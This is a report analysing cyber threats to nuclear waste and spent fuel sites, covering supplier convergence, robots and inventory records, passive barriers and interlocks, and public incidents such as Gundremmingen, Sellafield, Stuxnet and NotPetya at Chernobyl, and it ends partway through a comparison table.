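Benjamin and Hoff looked at threats to the UK's civil nuclear sector over about three years. They list ten, including ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until someone pays), faked identities in recruitment, and AI-assisted attacks. ONR published the paper with Dragos, but it is not official guidance or a regulatory requirement.

The first of the ten is convergence, which they expected by 2026. Each industrial control system used to have its own components. Suppliers have since bought each other and settled on common platforms, so systems that run very different processes now share most of their parts and differ mainly in their settings. This is convenient for owners, whose staff need to learn only one type of system, but it also helps attackers, who can turn what they learned in one attack into a reusable tool and apply it in another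 industry with few changes.

Benjamin and Hoff trace how malicious software for industrial equipment has developed since 2010. The early examples suited one technology at one site, while some of those found since 2022 could work against several sites. None of the examples they describe from after 2010 was found at a waste or spent fuel facility, so the warning for the back end of the fuel cycle is based on other industries.

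Dragos sells monitoring software, threat intelligence and expert help for OT, so it gains if readers are worried. Much of the white paper's advice is to monitor more and share more information. Its illustration of information-sharing features Neighborhood Keeper, a Dragos service, and the paper ends by inviting readers to request a demonstration. But the core of the argument does not depend on Dragos, because the IAEA had already observed in 2018 that control systems were becoming less diverse, and that an attack on technology common in other industries could also affect a nuclear facility.

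An attacker who knows how a controller works would still have to understand a waste plant's process to cause a particular physical effect there, and Benjamin and Hoff note that past attempts at disruption took extensive research. Convergence does more to help an attacker who only wants to stop work, since that takes much less knowledge of the plant. This fits Benjamin and Hoff's judgement that ransomware is the most likely disruptive threat to the sector, and that a highly destructive attack by a state is currently very unlikely.

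Keeping an unusual old system is also risky. Benjamin and Hoff describe such systems as expensive and easy to get wrong, and the people who understand them are retiring. According to the IAEA, using different designs makes important systems less likely to all share one weakness, but each design can have its own weaknesses. Variety is most useful between a main system and its backup, where a shared fault would disable both. It is much less useful if no one on staff understands the equipment.

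Standard products also make it harder to know what a site has bought. A single device may contain chips, built-in software and borrowed code from many companies. Benjamin and Hoff mention counterfeit parts, which may work at first and then fail early or reject updates. They think a well-funded attacker could secretly implant a chip, though they consider most past stories of this exaggerated or untrue. Only large organisations can test hardware and built-in software for tampering, and even they cannot check every component.

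The recommended protections are mostly documents and contract terms. Buyers should require a bill of materials listing a product's hardware and software components, so that they can quickly find out whether a newly discovered flaw affects them. The IAEA adds that a supplier should have a reliable way to receive and pass on reports of flaws throughout its contract, which may need to outlast the normal warranty. Long-term support matters at the back end because equipment may stay in use for decades, and many of the robots are adapted from products for other industries, whose customers may replace them much sooner.

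### Robots, cameras and digital models

Published guidance covers networks and suppliers in more detail than robots. The IAEA's control-system guide addresses equipment in general, so its advice has to be adapted for robots that walk, swim or crawl.

A mobile robot depends on a link that carries commands one way and pictures and measurements the other. If the link fails, the safest response is usually for the robot to stop, though stopping may create its own risk. Researchers at the University of Liverpool ran two workshops on nuclear robots with ONR, operators and developers, who discussed two laser cutters and two machines for handling or maintenance. *Regulating Safety and Security in Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck and Farrell, 2020) reports that the participants recognised that a failed robot can require a person to go back into the hazardous area. Even a loss of availability could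 therefore expose a worker to radiation.

The workshop participants also thought that a robot gives engineers more to assess, because someone must transport, clean and maintain it. They were discussing safety, but the same is true of security. A fixed crane stays in one zone, whereas a robot may inspect one building this week and another the next, and go to a maintenance workshop in between. The IAEA's rule for temporary and mobile equipment would confine the robot to one zone or a specified group of zones. Following that rule might be expensive for a site with only one robot.

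The IAEA says security policies should also restrict wireless networks. Cables are easier to protect than radio signals, though a trailing cable can be a hazard, as at Halden. Where radio is necessary, the receiving system should check that each message is valid, genuine and unaltered before acting on it. These checks must be quick, because the IAEA insists that security measures must not delay necessary operational or safety actions. An operator guiding an arm by camera would notice even a short lag.

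Workers now rely on cameras and sensors instead of looking through a lead-glass window, so they see only what the equipment and its software show them. The IAEA tells operators to consider that someone might falsify the data on a control-room screen to prevent or delay a manual safety action, such as a shutdown.

The IAEA also recommends checking incoming data before a control system uses them. One way is to compare readings that should agree. If a camera shows a cask on its stand but the crane's load cell still registers the cask's weight, the operator knows something is wrong and can stop. The comparison is useful only if the readings reach the operator by separate routes.

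Cameras also create a confidentiality problem, since a recording made for maintenance may show doors, guards and equipment. Benjamin and Hoff raise the same concern about smart glasses, which could help a technician follow instructions during a repair but also collect sensitive images. They do not call for a complete ban, because they expect future maintenance to need such devices.

Digital models are three-dimensional copies of a building or machine. Crews use them to plan a job, rehearse it and, in some trials, preview a robot's movements before approving them. If the model is wrong, crews may rehearse for a layout that differs from the real one. At a decommissioning site, a model can become wrong without an attack because dismantling keeps changing the building. Staff therefore need to compare the model with a fresh survey before relying on it, which would also catch some deliberate changes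 to the model.

A model is probably most valuable to an outsider for its information, because it combines drawings, photographs and radiation surveys that might otherwise be kept in separate files. Benjamin and Hoff recommend strict access controls and encryption for sensitive data, including backups and drafts. They warn that encryption may not protect the data for the life of the building, because someone could steal encrypted files now and decrypt them once a capable quantum computer exists, which estimates at the time put about ten years away. Switching to newer encryption could take more than a decade, so facilities whose layouts will still be sensitive in the 2040s need to start early.

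The IAEA's control-system guide also covers the computers engineers use to develop and simulate control systems. It recommends keeping these computers separate from the office and the working plant, and protecting files transferred between them. A model used only for training needs less protection than one that supplies a robot with its path, because an error in the path model can make the robot move incorrectly.

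### Inventory records

Inventory systems record what material a site has, where it is and what each container holds. Operators need them to plan shipments, prove that no nuclear material is missing and keep incompatible wastes apart.

False records are harder to deal with than a system outage. Staff can count drums or read their labels, but checking the contents of a sealed container takes a lot of work, so an error may go unnoticed until someone opens the container decades later. For nuclear material, the IAEA's recommendation groups accounting computers with safety and physical protection systems, so operators should not treat them as ordinary office computers.

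Benjamin and Hoff recommend keeping encrypted backups of important data offline and regularly testing that staff can restore them. A backup protects against ransomware, but it is less useful against a small change that nobody notices, because each new backup copies the error. Inspectors can check for such changes by comparing current data with older copies and separate paper or electronic records.

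Automation changes where records come from. Workers used to sign a form after tightening the bolts on a waste container. A robot can store the torque of every bolt and the result of every contamination check, so its records are more detailed and probably more accurate. But if one setting is wrong, the same mistake may appear in the records of hundreds of containers.

### Does more connection help the defenders?

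Benjamin and Hoff suggest that operators could make use of the trend towards connection instead of trying to reverse it. Connected systems produce data that can reveal unusual activity, and operators can compare their findings with those of other companies and government agencies. A site that noticed a suspicious pattern could then warn other sites.

This is a reasonable argument for better monitoring, but a weaker one for connecting equipment to the outside world. Benjamin and Hoff also point out that traffic in a deeply isolated network is usually so regular that monitoring tools can learn the normal pattern and raise few false alarms. A crane controller that exchanges the same few messages every day is much easier to monitor than an office network. Defenders can therefore see activity inside an air gap well, provided they install the tools and someone checks the results.

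An outside connection lets specialists elsewhere help and makes it faster to compare sites. A data diode can provide much of this by sending monitoring data out without letting commands in. It does not suit security products that depend on regular instructions from an internet service. For those cases, Benjamin and Hoff mention installing tools on site and blocking all programs except those on an approved list.

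Staffing may be the larger obstacle. The white paper predicts a shortage of people who understand both cybersecurity and old nuclear equipment, and more data will not help a site that has nobody to investigate alarms. Companies with capable security teams therefore benefit most from connecting, although every company that connects becomes more exposed.

### What automation adds

Five of the eight exposures (office links, removable media, remote maintenance, bought-in products and computerised records) also exist at plants where people still do much of the work by hand. Automation makes most of them larger, because each new machine adds another supplier, more software and more updates.

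The exposures around robots, cameras and models are more closely tied to automation, but some predate autonomy. Remote control already depended on cameras and signals, and pre-programmed machines added stored instructions that someone could change. Software that plans movements also depends on sensor readings and a digital model to work out where the machine should go. A false reading can therefore affect a self-directed machine's movement before anyone has looked, whereas a person steering a machine looks at the picture before each movement and may notice something odd.

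No public figures show how often each of these exposures leads to incidents, so they can't be ranked by frequency. Dias and colleagues found that operators, regulators and governments release little information about incidents, partly to protect sensitive details and partly for fear of losing public trust. Operators can therefore use the categories to see where to look, but to decide what to fix first, they have to work out what each system could do to the material if it went wrong.

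## What stands between a compromised computer and a release of radioactivity?

A computer cannot release radioactive material by itself. It can start, stop or misdirect a machine, or show a person false information, but something physical then has to break before any material escapes. Most waste and spent fuel sites have several barriers against this, and many of them contain no software. These barriers become more important as sites add connections and, as Dragos expects, the air gap gets harder to keep as a main line of defence.

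### Solid material, sealed containers and thick walls

The innermost barrier is the material itself. Ceramic fuel pellets melt only at about 2,800 °C, and vitrified waste stays in place even if the steel container around it cracks. A violent impact breaks either material mostly into lumps and grit, and only the small share that becomes fine dust can drift far. Fuel tubes also hold some radioactive gas, which would escape if a tube broke, but the gas accounts for a small part of the fuel's radioactivity.

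Liquid waste, plutonium powder and pond sludge lack this protection. Turning liquid waste into glass is therefore a security measure as well as a way of storing it, since no computer command can turn the glass back into liquid.

Sealed containers are the next barrier. In a pool, the metal tube around the fuel pellets is usually the only sealed layer, with several metres of water above it. In dry storage, a welded canister or a bolted cask surrounds the tubes as well. A loaded cask commonly weighs more than 100 tonnes, and most of that is steel or concrete.

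The concrete that shields workers from radiation is also far stronger than most of the machines behind it. The building has to hold in any dust or gas that escapes a container. Fans keep the air pressure in the most contaminated rooms lower than outside, so air leaks inwards. Filters clean the air before it leaves through a stack. The walls and filters work without commands, but the fans need power and a control system. If the fans stop, the building still holds back much of the dust, though less reliably.

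A passive barrier works without power, commands or people. The NRC's proposed security rule for reactors relies on this idea. An owner could avoid most of the rule's physical protection requirements by showing that no attack of the officially assumed strength could cause a large release, even without help from guards, alarms or operators. The NRC's computer security requirements would still apply where relevant.

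### Cranes that keep hold of their load

Spent fuel and waste are most exposed to machine errors while a crane is moving them. Older NRC guidance defines a load as "critical" if dropping it could cause an unacceptable release of radioactivity or make it harder to shut a reactor down safely. An operator can move such loads with a single-failure-proof crane, which holds its load even if any one part breaks. The crane may have, for example, a second rope and a second brake, each strong enough to hold the load alone.

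The NRC's *Issue 186* reviewed events between 1968 and 2002 involving cranes that owners could have upgraded to this standard. Most of the drops came from human error or badly run lifting programmes, which led to failures of the hoist rope or of the equipment below the hook. In all three drops of very heavy loads, the crane held but the rigging (the slings and fittings that attach the load) failed, so a better crane alone would not have prevented them. The NRC's *Control of Heavy Loads at Nuclear Facilities* endorses industry standards for both cranes and lifting devices below the hook.

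A container can prevent a release when a crane fails, as an accident at British Nuclear Fuels showed. An overhead crane was lowering a 14-tonne cylinder of a toxic chemical onto a weighing scale. Each end of the cylinder hung from its own hoist cable, so neither cable could back up the other, and when one failed, its end fell. According to Gill, in *Crane failure results in dropping of a heavy load*, nobody was hurt, no chemical escaped, and the cylinder suffered only scratched paint, although the scale was badly damaged. The main cause was a design change to the fittings at the ends of the cables.

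These accidents had mechanical or human causes, so they give no direct evidence about cyber attacks. They do show that dropping a load does not necessarily release radioactivity. They also show the limit of good lifting equipment. It protects against a broken part, but a crane in perfect order can still move a load at the wrong moment if its controls send the wrong command. Interlocks are meant to prevent that.

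### Interlocks and people who can stop the work

One simple interlock is a switch that cuts power to a hoist when the hook gets too close to the top of its travel. Another is a lock that keeps the door of a shielded cell shut while a detector inside reads high radiation. If the hoist switch is wired directly into the motor's power supply, it stops the motor regardless of what the control computer commands. Engineers can also write an interlock as a few lines of code in the controller, which is cheaper and easier to adjust, but that interlock is only as trustworthy as the controller.

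Good interlocks are also fail-safe, meaning that a loss of power or signal leaves the machine in a safe state. In many cranes, for example, springs clamp the brake shut and power is needed to open it, so a power cut leaves the load hanging still. ONR's guide to safety systems gives inspectors advice on interlocks and fail-safe design, and discusses the problems that complexity causes. A program is harder to test fully than a switch because it may have far more states than anyone could test, while a switch has only two.

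The last barrier is an operator who can stop the work, ideally with a button that cuts the power directly. People can react to things an interlock's designers never thought of, such as an odd noise or a container that is the wrong colour. But operators have to notice a problem before they can stop it, and in remote handling they depend on cameras and instruments to do so. They also need enough time to react, and they have more of it with cranes that carry casks, because these move slowly.

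Stopping is the safe choice for a crane or a robot arm, but the pumps that cool a liquid waste tank must keep running. For the tank, the equivalent of a stop button is a backup pump with its own controls and power supply, or a hose that staff can connect by hand before the liquid gets too hot.

### Why independence matters more than the number of barriers

Two barriers give much less protection than they appear to if one fault can disable both. ONR has separate guidance on four ways to prevent this: redundancy, diversity, segregation and layout. Redundancy means having a spare. Diversity means doing the same job in two different ways, for example with a program and with a wired switch. Segregation and layout keep the two apart so that a single fire or flood does not reach both. Two identical controllers running the same software are redundant but not diverse, because they share the same flaws.

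A calculation with invented figures shows how much this matters. Suppose that each year there is a 0.1 chance that someone breaks into a site's computers. If they do, there is a 0.05 chance that they reach the controls of the handling equipment. An independent protection, such as a wired interlock, then has a 0.001 chance of failing when needed. The yearly chance of an unsafe movement is:

0.1 × 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.000005, or 5 in a million

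Now suppose that the protection runs on the same software as the controls, so that it fails half the time once an intruder has compromised them:

0.1 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.0025, or 2.5 in a thousand

That is 500 times higher, although the site has the same number of barriers and is just as hard to break into. Engineers may not be certain which case they have, because old drawings can be wrong and a supplier may have used the same component in both systems. If they are 99 percent sure that the protection is independent, its overall chance of failure is 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.5, or about 0.006.

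| Protection (all figures invented) | Chance that it fails when needed | Yearly chance of an unsafe movement | Chance over 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly independent | 0.001 | 5 in a million | 0.025% |
| 99 percent sure to be independent | 0.006 | 30 in a million | 0.15% |
| Shares the compromised software | 0.5 | 2,500 in a million | 12% |

A one percent chance that the protection is not independent makes the result six times worse. For a site in this position, checking that the protection is independent would reduce the risk more than buying better protection.

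For a release to occur, the unsafe movement would also have to break a container and the material would have to get out of the building, so none of these figures is the chance of a release. If that happened after one unsafe movement in a hundred, the yearly chance of a release would be a hundredth of each yearly figure in the table, but sharing software would still make a release 500 times more likely.

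### Why the figures mislead

Multiplying probabilities like this works well for random machine failures, but much less well for attacks. A figure such as 0.001 usually comes from tests or operating records in which the protection failed about once in every thousand times it was needed. Those occasions arose by chance, whereas an attacker can choose when and where to strike.

Suppose a site has ten handling machines. The protection fails one time in a thousand on nine of them and one time in ten on the tenth. Random faults affect all ten machines equally, so on average the protection fails in about 1.1 percent of cases. An attacker who knew which machine was weakest would choose it every time, and the protection would fail in 10 percent of cases. Making the protection on the other nine machines ten times more reliable would not reduce that figure.

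The steps also depend on each other. Most people who break into company computers are probably criminals looking for money, and few would know how to operate a crane. The 0.05 in the example is an average over all intruders. A skilled and patient group would have a higher chance both of getting in and of reaching the controls, so multiplying the two averages understates the risk from the attackers who matter most.

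ONR warns that computer-based safety systems are "not amenable to traditional methods of reliability assessment". Engineers can measure how quickly a wired switch wears out, but a flaw in a program can stay hidden until certain conditions trigger it. ONR therefore expects several separate lines of evidence that such a system is adequate.

The calculation is still useful for comparing designs. The factor of 500 is the ratio of the two values for the protection (0.5 and 0.001), so errors in the guesses about intruders don't change it. A site can also decide whether its interlocks share software with its cranes, whereas it can't control how many people try to break in.

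### What governments expect

The *National Risk Register 2026* is the public version of the UK government's assessment of the most serious risks to the country. The previous edition, the *National Risk Register 2025*, had two entries for hypothetical attacks on civil nuclear sites. In the first, a physical attack spreads radioactive contamination beyond the site, which the register called "extremely unlikely". In the second, a cyber attack leads to the controlled shutdown of a power station as a precaution. The country loses some electricity for a while, and the reactor might take a long time to return to service.

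The government's view of the cyber attack had changed little since 2023. The Record's *UK explains likelihood of catastrophic cyberattacks — and its response plans* reports that the 2023 edition described the same shutdown, again with no contamination.

In 2026 the government merged the two entries into one, called "malicious attack: civil nuclear", and grouped it with threats from other states. Pashby (2026), in *UK's nuclear plants face risks of AI-powered cyber-attacks and insider threats*, quotes a response from EDF, the French company that operates Britain's nuclear power stations. EDF notes that the new entry does not describe a safety risk. In EDF's reading, the disruption "is not a direct result of the attack" but happens because the site stops normal operations until investigators have shown that the critical safety and security systems are unaffected.

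EDF has an obvious interest in a reassuring reading, but the register does include lethal cyber attacks. Its 2025 edition lists deaths as an expected result of a successful attack on the gas or electricity network. Officials were therefore willing to publish such a scenario where they thought one was plausible, and they did not publish one for nuclear sites.

Even so, the entry is weaker evidence than it may seem. The scenario that EDF quotes assumes, for planning purposes, that the investigation ends well, which doesn't show that every investigation would. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* explains that each entry describes the worst plausible version of a risk "after excluding highly unlikely extremes", so the method may leave out a release caused through computers. Many waste stores will also stand for decades, but the guide says that officials judge malicious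 risks over two years because such threats change quickly.

The 2025 edition of the register gave cyber attacks on infrastructure a likelihood of 5 to 25 percent and physical attacks 1 to 5 percent. These figures are averages for groups of targets that include gas, electricity and fuel supply, so neither is an estimate for nuclear sites. The 2025 cyber scenario concerned a power station. The register had no equivalent scenario for a reprocessing plant or a waste silo, where there is no reactor to shut down and the material is in a different form.

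ONR's latest annual report on the industry found the sector "safe and secure" but its cyber security less mature than expected, according to nuclear-news' *Nuclear regulator says sector safe and secure but calls for stronger leadership* (2026). Both findings can be true if safety depends mainly on barriers that an intruder on the network cannot affect.

The American assessment deals directly with spent fuel. In its proposed rule, the NRC argues that putting all of a site's fuel into robust casks "significantly lowers the potential consequences of radiological sabotage", and uses this to justify lighter security rules for some stores. The proposal follows a presidential order to cut unnecessary burdens on the industry, so the NRC had a reason to look for rules to relax. The physics of passive cooling still supports its argument, but the NRC is comparing cask storage with an operating reactor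 and considering only sabotage.

### What the barriers do not prevent

Most of these barriers do little to prevent the theft of separated plutonium. A crane designed never to drop its load, for example, doesn't stop someone from removing a small container. Plutonium stores depend more on guards, locks, alarms and regular counts of the material. Computers support several of these, so fewer barriers may stand between a compromised computer and serious harm from theft than from a release.

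False records can go undetected even when every physical barrier and alarm works, because a drum with the wrong label is sealed just as well as one with the right label. Checks on records therefore have to be independent, just as an interlock has to be separate from the controls.

Stoppages are different because the barriers can cause them. An interlock works by halting a machine, and an operator who suspects an intrusion is right to stop work. In the register's scenario, the disruption comes from such precautions. The stoppage may be long. One estimate was that Sellafield could take up to 18 months to fully recover its IT systems after a successful ransomware attack.

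Another example with invented figures shows why this matters for safety. Suppose an old silo has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking in any year until workers have emptied it, and each year there is a one-in-a-hundred chance of a computer failure that delays the work by 18 months. The delay adds 0.0015 to the chance of a leak, so the yearly risk from such failures is 0.01 × 0.0015, or 15 in a million. That is three times the chance of an unsafe movement at the site with independent protection, and it is the chance of an actual leak. At such a silo, restoring the computers quickly would prevent more releases than improving the interlock.

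## What incidents are on the public record?

The best-documented case of malware near fuel-handling equipment comes from Gundremmingen, a nuclear power station in Bavaria. In April 2016, during preparations for maintenance on unit B, staff found two malicious programs, Conficker and Ramnit, on a computer that displayed and recorded the movements of the fuel-loading machine. This machine lifts fuel assemblies in and out of the reactor. Operators who handle spent fuel remotely rely on similar machines and screens, though Gundremmingen was a power station rather than a waste site.

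RWE, the utility that ran the plant, had added the display software in 2008, according to Reuters' *German nuclear plant infected with computer viruses, operator says* (2016). RWE said the malware did not appear to have threatened operations, because the plant was isolated from the internet. A spokesperson told the newspaper Die Zeit that the malware had reached only computers, not the equipment that handles the fuel, according to IBTimes UK.

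Nobody seems to have aimed the malware at Gundremmingen. Criminals had spread Conficker and Ramnit indiscriminately for years, and Conficker alone had infected millions of computers. The makers had also lost the servers they used to control the programs, in 2009 for Conficker and in 2015 for Ramnit.

An ordinary virus scanner would have recognised either program, but the display computer had no scanner and ran an outdated operating system. Industrial computers often run outdated systems because an update may need official approval or may stop other software from working. The malware probably arrived on a USB stick. Isolation stopped it from contacting anyone outside but did not keep it out. The IAEA warns of this weakness when operators rely on an air gap alone.

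RWE tightened its security afterwards. The main cost was the staff time spent tracing the infection and cleaning the equipment.

Mikko Hypponen of the Finnish security company F-Secure told Reuters that such infections were surprisingly common and generally harmless unless someone had targeted the plant. He said an aircraft maker cleaned phone malware out of its cockpits every week because factory workers charged their phones there. Untargeted malware can still cause harm. Reuters also describes a 2013 case in which a technician's infected USB drive brought a virus into the turbine controls of an American power company, and the plant was offline for three weeks.

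### Eighteen drives or eighteen systems?

Published accounts of the Gundremmingen incident differ on how far the malware spread and whether it shut the plant down. RWE reported the infected display system and also malware on 18 removable drives, mostly USB sticks, used with office computers that it maintained separately from the plant's operating systems.

Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), which the US Department of Energy funded, instead reports that the malware was on 18 systems in the network used to oversee fuel handling. It also reports that the plant shut down for two days while staff removed the malware and checked other computers.

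RWE's version is much more likely to be right, because the company had examined the equipment, while the laboratory worked from public information six years later. The number 18 appears in both accounts, so someone probably mistook 18 drives for 18 computers.

Fluxenergie's *Drie van de acht kerncentrales in Duitsland staan stil* quotes a German report that Unit B had been off the grid since 7 April for a major overhaul. The laboratory dates the discovery of the malware to 17 days later, so the malware cannot have caused the shutdown.

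The two-day figure probably comes from the press. IBTimes UK reported that the plant had shut down as a precaution on Sunday 24 April and was still shut on Tuesday 26 April. Idaho National Laboratory lists a similar news story among its references, with a headline about malware shutting down the plant. Staff may well have paused some of the overhaul work while they cleaned the computers, but that would not have been a reactor shutdown.

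The laboratory also estimates that staff could have understood the problem about four hours sooner if they had noticed the early signs. This estimate relies on a generic timeline of Conficker's behavior, so it is weak evidence about Gundremmingen, where the malware could have been present for years before anyone looked.

In the Bavarian parliament, opposition politicians Bause, Hartmann and colleagues (2016) asked in *Bericht über die IT-Sicherheit im AKW Gundremmingen* how many devices had malware on them, how long it had been there, and why nobody had found it during earlier annual overhauls. If the malware had arrived that month, the overhaul checks had worked well, but if it had arrived in 2009, they had missed it about seven times.

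Bause and colleagues also asked whether the malware had played any part in an earlier incident in which a fuel assembly fell. A computer that displays and records movements would not normally be able to cause such a fall. The parliament's environment committee supported the request for a report but removed the June 2016 deadline, according to the Bayerischer Landtag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Umwelt und Verbraucherschutz* (2016).

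### The Sellafield prosecution

Sellafield is the most important case for the back end of the fuel cycle, although nobody has shown that an attack took place there. The site holds more radioactive waste than any other nuclear facility in the world, as well as large stocks of plutonium. In June 2024 its operator, Sellafield Ltd, pleaded guilty to three offences after a prosecution by ONR. All three were failures to follow the security plan that ONR had approved for the site. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Sellafield Ltd fined £332,500 for cyber security shortfalls* lists them:

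- By March 2021, the company had failed to arrange the required annual health checks of its operational technology.
- By March 2022, it had failed to arrange the same checks of its information technology.
- By March 2023, it had failed to protect sensitive nuclear information adequately on its IT network.

The plan required testers approved under CHECK, a British government scheme for companies that examine computer security. A missed test means that nobody suitably qualified and independent has confirmed that the system is sound, though it doesn't prove that the system is weak. This matters a great deal for operational technology, because the argument that a site is safe may depend on its cranes, ventilation and alarms working as designed.

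The shortfalls lasted from 2019 to 2023. ONR said that people had known about them for a considerable time and that Sellafield Ltd had not responded effectively to the regulator's interventions and guidance. The company had recognised that a successful phishing email or a malicious insider could cause the loss of important systems or data.

In October 2024 the court fined the company £332,500 and ordered it to pay £53,253.20 in prosecution costs. The judge, Paul Goldspring, placed its culpability at the high end of "medium". The total of £385,753.20 is less than two hours' spending for the site, which spends well over £2 billion a year. Because the company is publicly owned, taxpayers paid the bill. The public conviction probably put more pressure on managers than the fine did.

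The estimate that IT recovery could take up to 18 months also comes from this case. An ONR inspector made it in 2023 when considering how a successful ransomware attack might affect work to reduce the site's worst hazards. The attack was hypothetical, and 18 months was the inspector's upper limit rather than a forecast.

ONR found no evidence that anyone had exploited the weaknesses. After the sentencing, it said the site had improved over the previous year under new leadership and with more resources. In early 2025 it relaxed its oversight of Sellafield's physical security but remained concerned about cyber security. In 2026 ONR found that cyber security in the British nuclear industry as a whole was less mature than expected, but this does not show whether Sellafield itself still fell short.

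### The hacking allegations

The Guardian had made much more serious claims in December 2023. It reported that groups linked to Russia and China had hacked Sellafield's networks, that the breaches dated back to at least 2015, and that senior staff had covered them up. According to the newspaper, experts had found "sleeper" malware, which stays hidden until activated, and it was unclear whether it had been fully removed.

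Sellafield Ltd denied this, saying it had no records or evidence of a successful attack by state actors of the kind the newspaper described. It was also highly confident that no such malware was on its systems. ONR said it too had seen no evidence of such an attack, but confirmed that the site was not meeting some of the cyber security standards ONR required.

The guilty pleas do not settle the dispute, because the charges concerned missed checks and poor protection of information, and the prosecution did not have to prove that anyone had broken in. The charges also covered a later period than the earliest alleged breaches. ONR's statement after the sentencing covered only the failings in the case. It counts against the allegations, but it did not come from a public inquiry into what happened in 2015.

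How much weight to give a lack of evidence depends on how good the monitoring was. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 20 percent chance that someone has broken into a network. If the site's monitoring would detect nine intrusions out of ten and finds nothing, the chance of an undetected intrusion is:

(0.2 × 0.1) ÷ (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) = about 2 percent

If the monitoring would detect only three out of ten, the same result is much less reassuring:

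(0.2 × 0.7) ÷ (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8) = about 15 percent

Sellafield Ltd described its monitoring as robust, but it had missed independent checks during part of the period. The hacking claims appear unproven, because the Guardian relied largely on unnamed sources and no technical evidence has been made public. However, the company admitted the security failings in court.

### Natanz

Bause and colleagues mentioned a different case, Stuxnet, to show that malware can do damage without an internet connection. Security researchers discovered Stuxnet in 2010, after it had disrupted centrifuges at Natanz, an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has officially admitted responsibility.

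Stuxnet changed the speed of the fast-spinning centrifuges while the operators' screens continued to show normal readings. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that Stuxnet may have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges, based partly on how many Iran removed and replaced around the end of 2009. Iran's president at the time, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, acknowledged that software had caused problems in some of the centrifuges.

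The clearest example of a cyber-physical attack on a nuclear facility is the one at Natanz. It showed that false information can keep operators from intervening, since the machines appeared to be running well and the operators had little reason to stop them.

The case is less useful for estimating the danger at a waste site. Uranium is enriched before it goes into a reactor, when it is only weakly radioactive. The centrifuges were also unusually easy to damage, because a modest change of speed could break them. A dry storage cask has no moving parts, and most cranes at the back end are slow and heavily built. Stuxnet's makers also needed detailed knowledge of one plant and, by most accounts, the resources of a state. If Benjamin and Hoff are right about reusable tools, some of this work may now be easier.

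### Chernobyl and the loss of monitoring

The 2017 incident at Chernobyl caused far less damage than Stuxnet but happened at a back-end site. The plant's last reactor had closed in 2000, leaving spent fuel in storage and a long decommissioning project. On 27 June 2017, a destructive program called NotPetya spread through Ukrainian companies and government offices, then to businesses around the world. At Chernobyl, it forced staff to disconnect Windows computers, which disabled the automated radiation monitoring.

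After the NotPetya malware hit Chernobyl, staff went back to measuring radiation by hand. The agency that manages the exclusion zone said that radiation levels remained normal and the plant's technical systems were working as usual. The site lost some information, but the malware did not affect the fuel or the structures around it. The British and American governments later blamed the Russian military for NotPetya. Chernobyl was one of thousands of victims, and there is no indication that the attackers targeted it specifically.

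The manual fallback worked because the material was changing slowly. For fuel that has been out of a reactor for at least 16 years, a reading every few hours may be enough to show that nothing is wrong. The outage would have been more serious during a leak, because people would have learned about the leak later and might have had to enter a contaminated area to measure it.

In January 2003 a computer worm called Slammer got into the network of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio and disabled a display of safety information for nearly five hours. As at Gundremmingen, the malware was not aimed at the plant. Operators still had other instruments, and the reactor had already been shut down for almost a year because of corrosion, which made the consequences milder than they might have been.

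### Stolen information

Other nuclear operators have lost information without any known effect on their equipment. By 2016, Security Affairs, a cyber security news site, had counted three publicly known attacks on nuclear plants: Monju in Japan, Korea Hydro and Nuclear Power in South Korea, and Gundremmingen in Germany.

In January 2014, malware infected a control-room computer at Monju, an experimental reactor in Japan. Staff used the computer for office work, and it did not control the reactor. It held emails and training records, and the operator believed some data might have leaked.

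In December 2014, hackers published plant drawings and staff details taken from Korea Hydro and Nuclear Power, a South Korean company, and threatened to cause damage unless it closed three reactors. The company kept them running, and no attack on the reactors followed. South Korean prosecutors later blamed North Korea.

A similar theft from a waste operator could do harm for much longer, because a reactor may close within a few decades but some waste stores must stay secure for a century. This is why Sellafield's failure to protect sensitive information was serious even without evidence of a theft.

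### A British power plant in 2026

In July 2026 a cyber attack shut down a small British electricity generator for four days, according to The Irish Times' *Iran-linked hackers accused of cyberattack that shut down British power plant* (2026). The plant has not been named, but it was not a nuclear power station, because Britain's are all large.

The Telegraph broke the story on 22 August and blamed hackers linked to Iran. Other outlets followed within two days, but most repeated the same account. *Iran-backed hackers shut down UK power plant for four days* (Tracey, 2026) attributes the report of the shutdown to British newspapers, and *Iran-linked hackers shut down a UK power plant for four days* (Stan, 2026) attributes the accusation to the Telegraph. Counting each article as separate confirmation would greatly overstate the evidence.

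The outlets also differed in how certain they were about who was responsible. Tracey's headline calls the hackers "Iran-backed", while Zorz (2026), in *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days*, describes the link as suspected. Tahir (2026), in *UK energy alert issued after Iranian cyber attack on power plant*, says the suspected link is to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces.

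The government's response makes the incident easier to believe than the attribution. Slashdot's *Iran-linked Cyberattackers Shut Down a UK Power Plant for Four Days* (2026) quotes a BBC report that the energy department contacted the power industry and that officials said the energy system had never been at risk. The government would have had little reason to do either if nothing had happened.

The timing gives some support to the claim about Iran, though it is weak evidence on its own. *Britain ‘must brace for more Iranian cyber attacks’* (Sabur, 2026) reports that the shutdown happened at around the same time as a series of attacks on American water systems. Jen Easterly, a former head of the American cyber security agency CISA, told Sabur that Western countries should expect more attacks, but she did not present proof about this one.

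For waste and spent fuel sites, the case mainly shows that an attack can stop an industrial site for days without harming the wider system. The type of equipment and the reason for the shutdown are not public. The plant's computers may have failed, or its owner may have switched it off as a precaution. The case is therefore weak evidence of whether the same attackers could stop a nuclear site.

The likely length of a stoppage also varies widely. Sellafield's worst-case recovery time is 18 months, more than a hundred times as long as four days. A small generator has one main job, whereas Sellafield has hundreds of facilities and needs records, permits and communications to coordinate work across them.

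### How the incidents compare

The table separates the strength of the evidence from the seriousness of the incident. It includes the unproven Sellafield allegations and an attack on an unnamed plant that the head of the IAEA mentioned in 2016.

| Incident | System affected | Physical effect | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davis-Besse, 2003 | Safety display | None; reactor already shut down | Strong |
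| Natanz, about 2009–2010 | Centrifuge controls | Perhaps 1,000 centrifuges destroyed | Strong for the sabotage; the number is an estimate |
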